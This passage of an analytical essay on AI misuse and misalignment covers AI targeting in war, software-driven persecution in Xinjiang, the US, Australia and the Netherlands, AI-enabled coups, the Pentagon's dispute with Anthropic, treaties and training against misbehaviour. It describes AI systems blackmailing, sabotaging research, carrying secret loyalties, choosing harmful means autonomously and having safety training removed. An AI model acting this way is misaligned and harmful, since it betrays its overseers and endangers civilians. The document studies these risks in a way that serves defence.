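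When the machine also chooses the means, the harm no longer comes only from a human purpose. Maven can already turn damage reports into a new list of targets. Suppose a commander connected that process to autonomous weapons, told the system to stop enemy missile launches and left it running for a week. The system might infer that the launch crews depend on a nearby power station, which also supplies a hospital, and destroy the station. The commander chose the goal but never considered the power station. This would be the kind of misalignment that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, at least until the commander learned about the hospital and let the system carry on.

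No published account of Gaza, Venezuela or Iran describes a system with that much freedom. In the cases that outsiders can examine, people chose the enemy, set the thresholds and decided how much checking to do. But the commanders in the Iran war valued speed, and each human decision slows the system down. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Commanders who judge a campaign by the number of targets it hits have a reason to let the system choose the means as well. By July, however, the head of Central Command had reportedly warned that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted and the war was still not won.

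## Automated persecution

Persecution means using institutional power to harm people for their identity, beliefs or dissent. It is automated when software helps select the victims, decide what happens to them or enforce the decision. The officers who used Lavender were looking for fighters, whereas police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used software to look for people who had studied the Quran without permission or whose relatives called from abroad.

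### Xinjiang's police platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. From late 2016 the Chinese government sent up to a million of them to "political education" camps. Police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose whom to investigate. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people it flags as suspicious.

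*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes a reverse-engineered copy of the officers' app from November 2017. The app listed 36 types of person for officials to watch. A few types had some connection with violence, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up. Others included people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door, used an unusual amount of electricity or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

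Much of the system seems to run on simple rules. For example, if someone drives a car registered to another person, the platform instructs an officer to investigate. These rules don't require advanced AI, though the central system may do more than the app reveals.

Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018. One of them, "Ms. T", had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch called the number, her sister answered. The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and it contains no allegation that those people had committed violence. About four in five of them were detained because of something a relative had done.

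The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a leaked confidential document, reports that during one week in June 2017 the platform sent officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 people.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
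| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Unaccounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if all 419 people missing from its categories had been cleared, that would be fewer than one person in fifty. The figures are approximate because the totals for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the overall total.

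The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that investigated them. Forgery is hard to believe, because separate evidence points to much the same process. Relatives abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu list, and the Associated Press (AP) interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. The regional government told AP that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and doesn't target any ethnic group.

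### How much did the software decide?

Officially, people made the decisions. Human Rights Watch found that police and other administrators decided whom to detain, apparently without prosecutors or courts. Kang (2025) reports in the AP investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that the software compiled a file on each person, with tags such as "went on pilgrimage". Administrators questioned people and calculated risk scores, often out of 100, deducting points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur.

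Many officers seem to have treated the list as an order. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, told AP that officers heard that "computers cannot lie". When the platform flagged a pharmacist, Parida Qabylqai, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss assumed it was a mistake. Then he saw her name on the system and told her she would end up in the camps.

Officers had arrest quotas and good reason to be afraid, so what looks like automation bias may have had other causes too. One official told Human Rights Watch that quotas led his colleagues to arrest drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. They didn't need software to do that, but the platform gave officers a steady supply of names and an excuse for not asking questions.

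It also helped the government control its own staff. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and the platform can flag them too. Kang describes a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps before his own name came up. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant sent to help arrest him, was too frightened to resist.

The platform directed the work of police and officials but replaced few of them. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 police officers for the crackdown, and since 2014 it had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households. If the two groups didn't overlap, there was about one officer or official for every 43 Turkic Muslims.

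### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The US government has used AI and simpler software to choose which foreigners to investigate, arrest or expel. Enforcing immigration law becomes persecution if officials single people out for their opinions or ethnicity.

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a visa is a privilege and that the country need not host visitors who support terrorists or disrupt its universities. In January 2026, the department said it had revoked more than 100,000 visas in a year, including about 8,000 student visas. Many of these revocations had other stated grounds, such as overstaying or criminal offences.

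William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. The trial evidence suggested that people did more of the work of finding targets than AI did. Investigators reviewed more than 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel, and wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. Of the American cases, this one best fits the definition of persecution, and it could have happened without AI.

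A cruder program affected far more students. In spring 2025, a team of 10 to 20 officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database and found about 6,400 matches. The government then terminated more than 4,700 students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Some of these students had only a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. Judges around the country issued dozens of orders against these terminations, and within weeks the government began restoring the records.

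Immigration officers from ICE use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. The Department of Homeland Security defends it as a lawful and accurate way to check identity and immigration status. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the app in January 2026, said officers had used it more than 100,000 times. Even if only one result in 1,000 were wrong, that would be about 100 mistakes.

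According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE officials said a match is "definitive" and officers may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. If so, the software makes the decision, at least until the person reaches a lawyer. But officers still choose whose face to scan. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let agents in Los Angeles resume stops based partly on apparent ethnicity, language, location and type of work while a legal challenge continued.

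### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Automation can also cause severe harm when nobody intends persecution. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied mostly on simple arithmetic. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. They correctly reported no income while on benefits. But averaging their income over the year implied that they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the agency would demand money back unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

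Staff used to check about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and the automated scheme could handle that many in a week. It raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. A royal commission heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and its 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel".

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between about 2005 and 2019, and the government has since recognised more victims. Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of the costs, might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and some had children taken into care.

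From 2013, software also gave applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored that way. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government later acknowledged institutional racism in the tax authority.

Human purposes clearly explain the Xinjiang case, where the government wanted to detain people it considered disloyal. In Australia and the Netherlands, the governments wanted to save money and catch fraud, and the harm was a by-product. Both cases resemble the farm whose pumps emptied the river, because an institution pursued something it could measure and neglected what the measure left out. But the institutions pursued these goals themselves, using software only to do sums and sort files.

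The cases also became harder to excuse as officials learned more. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful without a change in legislation. Anyone who kept the scheme going despite knowing this and understanding what the debts would do to people knowingly accepted the harm, which makes it misuse. It still wasn't persecution, because the scheme didn't select people for their identity or beliefs. The Dutch case comes closer, since nationality affected who came under suspicion, even if nobody set out to harm foreigners.

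For prevention, it matters more that people made the decisions than that they had bad purposes. A ban on persecution wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, but a rule requiring staff to check each debt before sending it out might have.

### The need for human cooperation

Persecutions and coups have usually needed many people's help, and any of those people might refuse or talk. Machines could remove that check.

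Suppose each participant in a secret plot has a 1% chance of refusing or telling somebody, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 90% with ten participants, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. Replacing most of the participants with software would therefore make the plot much safer for the plotters.

People's decisions depend on what they expect others to do, though. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the researcher draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most try to join the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the coup conclude that everyone else supports it.

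*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. So a coup may not need many active helpers, but it does need most of the army to stand aside.

Some refusals have clearly mattered. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the public and Congress against Nixon.

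The record on persecution is much less encouraging. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men that served in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, the commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at once. Others dropped out later, but the battalion still took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews. Refusal is a poor safeguard if enough people remain to carry out the orders.

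The Xinjiang official who described the arrest quotas to Human Rights Watch said that colleagues later stopped checking properly. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, report that everything was fine. The official didn't know whether this came from conscience or tiredness. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that exhausted staff can protect people almost as well as principled ones. Having software do the checks would remove the protection that comes from fatigue.

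Counting recorded refusals probably understates how much refusal matters, because rulers avoid giving orders they expect people to disobey. Davidson thinks an American president would get little help from the armed forces in a coup, since soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Such loyalty can deter a president from attempting a coup, so that no soldier ever has to refuse an order.

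### How AI could remove the check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Open loyalty to a leader. A government replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey one person. For example, it might train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.
- Secret loyalty. AI systems that are secretly loyal to a company's chief executive pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design, including military ones.
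- Exclusive access. A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack. They might break into the system that advises army officers and have it tell all of them that the coup has already won.

The last example would be far more convincing than the radio station. The plotters wouldn't need to replace the whole army either. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

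Forethought expects armies to check carefully whom robots obey before buying them, but it worries that a war or an arms race would cut the testing short. It also points out that a head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. These arguments are persuasive about open loyalty, but secret loyalty is more speculative, because in 2025 Forethought described the deceptions that researchers could train into AI as basic and easy to discover.

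Critics can also reply that rivals would have powerful AI of their own. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead of the rest. But several competing companies would offer little protection if the government bought all its military systems from one of them.

Another objection is that the machines might not stay loyal. Forethought accepts that a leader could seize power with misaligned AI systems, which might then take it for themselves. That risk makes a coup less attractive to a sensible plotter, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would partly restore the check that human refusal used to provide.

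The likelihood of any of this is hard to estimate. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That is the judgement of one researcher who specialises in the subject, and there is no record of similar events to test it against.

The argument seems stronger for coups than for the persecution of a minority. A coup against an elected government has to overcome soldiers and officials who may sympathise with the coup's opponents. Governments have often found enough willing people to persecute an unpopular minority, so replacing those people with machines might remove a check that was already weak.

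Automating persecution takes much less advanced technology than automating a coup. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let leaders enforce laws selectively against their opponents. Robodebt's designers had already replaced most of the human checking with arithmetic, and the American officials who checked 1.3 million students needed only a small team and a database.

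Replacing people with machines would also remove witnesses. The Aksu list came from an anonymous source in Xinjiang, and Kang's investigation relied on leaked emails and former officials. If software had chosen the victims and machines had made the arrests, there might have been nobody to leak the list. The sources didn't stop the detentions, but from 2019 public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang slowed the flow of American technology to the Chinese police.

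## How far misuse by people and institutions can be limited

The hope that misuse is tractable depends on existing restraints such as courts, contracts and treaties. These are least reliable when a government is misusing the AI, because it may write the law, sign the contracts and decide what the public gets to know.

### Laws and courts

A legislature can ban a use of AI whichever company supplies the model. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned several practices that make surveillance and persecution easier, including

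- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified harm;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- using biometric data to infer race, religion or political opinions;
- live face recognition by police in public places.

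Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act restricts governments much less. Police may still use live face recognition to find missing people, stop a terrorist attack or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded video, which fall under looser rules. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies. None of the Act applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include a European equivalent of Lavender.

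In March 2025, weeks after the first bans in the EU AI Act took effect, Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act. In June a huge crowd marched through Budapest anyway, and police later said they would not penalise the marchers. The size of the crowd probably protected them more than the Act did.

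Courts have stopped some government systems. In February 2020, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch program that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in court that a debt calculated by income averaging under its Robodebt scheme was unlawful, but by then the scheme had run for four years.

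Both programs affected people who knew about them and could sue. Secret programs are much harder to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Courts also can't undo a death caused by a strike.

### The Pentagon's demand

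Governments can restrain themselves through procurement rules, the terms on which their agencies buy things. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, but exempted national security systems. The Pentagon has used procurement to loosen restraints. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

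This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which sets usage limits (contractual or technical bars on specified uses of its model). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of it undisputed. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and Anthropic dropped most but kept those two.

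On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

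Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance, arguing that the law has not caught up with AI's ability to assemble the data that agencies buy without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life. He objected more narrowly to fully autonomous weapons, writing that they may prove critical to national defence, but that current AI isn't reliable enough to power them and proper guardrails don't exist.

As the first objection shows, "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard because it prohibits only what the law already forbids and still allows harmful uses that are legal.

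The Pentagon had two main reasons for its demand. One was democratic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, which he thought belonged to the president and the American people. The other was reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits.

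Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Maduro. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The democratic argument deserves weight because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company able to veto military operations could abuse that power too. But Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms all along, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

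The government went much further. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Amodei had pointed out that no American company had ever received this label. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

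### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly every claim. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the administration. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting.

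By then, the government had little technical case left. It no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a July hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That may be true, but the argument applies equally to models from the companies that replaced Anthropic.

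Lin's ruling protects a company that criticises the government, but gives less protection to the company's usage limits. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, the majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

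The majority also saw no retaliation. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for advocating AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, shares that worry. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

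The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond contracts. If training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, a company might qualify as a supply-chain risk for training its model to refuse to spy on citizens. Forethought hoped that limits built into AI systems would still hold if a leader removed other safeguards, but on this reading of the law, a defence secretary could exclude the companies that build in such limits.

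The government can also reasonably argue that it should be able to drop a supplier whose product may not do what it needs. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon in court. The argument is a better justification for choosing another supplier than for applying a label meant for saboteurs.

Further rulings are likely. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,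 Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label upheld in September remains in force.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of AI for long. OpenAI announced a deal within a day of the deadline. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and the stated purpose was "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). By September, about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, including everything on Maven, Michael said (Vincent,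 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The terms differ in wording and in who controls the safeguards.

| Company | Permitted use | Stated limits | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Broad national security use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only; Anthropic could not see or block what the military did |
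| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud and has staff involved |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight | Google must help adjust safety settings at the government's request and has no veto |

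OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. This is plausible, because a company that runs the model on its own terms can monitor its use, whereas Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. Two days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans using commercially purchased data. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had complained about that gap the week before, so the dispute may have led the Pentagon to make a real concession, but to OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

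The weapons clause offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI is better protected by supplying its models only through the cloud, which it believes rules out their use inside a fully autonomous weapon. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

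Google's agreement with the Pentagon sets weaker limits. It gives the company no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, and requires it to help change its safety settings, according to Tom's Hardware. Protests by Google's staff ended its work on Project Maven in 2018. This time close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but the company went ahead, Fortune (2026) reports. The Pentagon had already signed up other suppliers, so a staff revolt at Google alone would have disrupted its work much less than in 2018.

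Competition between suppliers makes refusal less effective. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing some harmful use, independently of the others. With one supplier, the government has a 50% chance of being stopped. With four, it is stopped only if all of them refuse, and the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Michael regards the move to several suppliers as sensible insurance against any one model falling behind. It is, but it also helps the government get around a supplier that refuses on ethical grounds. A law would bind all four suppliers at once, whereas Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warns that contracts alone remain open to loopholes.

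Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies agreed to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected that wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests.

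### Restricting access, and models anyone can download

Developers can also withhold a capable model from those likely to misuse it. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed government officials before giving access to anyone outside the company.

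This can delay criminals and foreign governments, but a developer's own government is often among the first customers. Judge Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

Usage limits and access restrictions depend on the developer controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer can't monitor these users for abuse or ban them. Users can also retrain the model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

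A licence does not stop a foreign army from using an AI model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them. The hackers behind the fully automated attacks that Google found in 2026 had also hosted some of their own models.

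Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and the largest need expensive hardware. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left out text relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge.

That approach suits biological weapons better than surveillance. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but it can't remove the ability to summarise a conversation or search a list of names. A government that wants to sort through its citizens' messages also doesn't need the most capable model. An open-weight model from last year may be good enough, and today's leading companies couldn't withdraw it even if they all agreed to.

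### Treaties on military AI

A treaty can bind governments that no company or domestic court can restrain, if they agree to it. Arms control has had successes. By July 2023, countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared under the 1993 convention. But it has also failed to stop governments determined to cheat. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and went on to use chemical weapons.

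Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than chemical weapons. A nerve agent leaves chemical traces, but a drone that waits for human approval before attacking may look identical to one that doesn't and differ from it only by a software update.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

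The United States and China have made more general promises. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). China said, more vaguely, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

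These words commit neither country to much. The officer who spent only 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was still involved in a military decision. At the Geneva talks in 2022, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including being impossible to stop and killing indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want a weapon it couldn't stop, so a ban defined that way would leave most autonomous weapons legal. A useful rule would have to set minimum standards for human review, and inspectors would need access to records that armies prefer to keep secret.

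### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people expect too much from controls on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a model usually lacks the context to determine what its output is for. If someone asks for a persuasive email to a company's staff, the text may be identical whether the email is marketing or the start of a fraud. An email filter or a browser that blocks the fraudulent link has that context, and it works just as well against fraud committed with an open-weight model.

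They extend this into a case for resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Banks can check unusual payments with a phone call, software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and laboratories that make DNA can screen orders. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right, cheap and effective measures should still be available, which is a good sign for tractability.

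In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, argued that people are already adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Slow institutions delay the harm that comes from reorganising an army or a police force around AI, but they also delay the defences that resilience depends on, and a criminal gang can change its methods faster than a hospital can replace its computers. Some harms also leave little time to recover. An engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine.

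The 2025 essay excludes military AI on the grounds that it needs separate analysis, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. Its examples are mostly fraudsters, hackers and terrorists, whom the state helps to stop. When the state itself misuses AI, it may also run the defences, and a ministry that screens messages for fraud could use the same system to look for dissent.

Protecting people from misuse by a government requires defences that the government doesn't control, such as independent courts, a press that can sue to obtain contracts, and encryption that police can't remove. Limiting the data that exists also helps. Suppose a law required phone companies and data brokers to delete location records after a week. Police who wanted to know who had attended a march two months earlier would have no location records to search, whichever model they used and whatever its supplier had agreed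 to. A later government that repealed the law still couldn't recover the records already deleted.

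## How far machine goals can be corrected or avoided

Developers, customers and governments would all like AI agents to follow their instructions, which is a good reason to think unwanted machine goals are a more tractable problem than human misuse. A police force that finds surveillance useful, by contrast, will resist a law that limits it. Unwanted machine goals are also a technical problem, which researchers can study with experiments they could not run on a dictator, such as putting the same model through the same situation a thousand times and changing one detail each time.

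The opposing argument is that nobody would know when they had corrected a machine's goal. Nobody can yet determine a model's goal by examining its internals, whereas an inspector can check whether a phone company has deleted its location records. When a developer trains away some bad behaviour, the goal may have changed, or the model may only have learned when to avoid that behaviour. Some researchers would rather avoid this difficulty by building powerful systems that have no goals.

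### Teaching a model the reasons

The blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests gave the company a well-defined fault to fix. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training ended before those tests became public. The experiments measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of invented dilemma, where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

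Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI declined to do wrong cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers changed the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values. To get this reasoning, they told the model writing the examples to weigh things like honesty, rules and human authority, and deleted that instruction before training.

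In the most efficient examples, a person with a reasonable aim asks about breaking a norm or getting round some oversight to achieve it. The AI faces no dilemma itself, and gives advice that fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
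|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in a dilemma does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person in a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, and this step mattered most. Without it, the rate was 19%.

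The model trained on advice also did best overall when an automated auditor tested models in a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases that resemble the test risky, because it can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

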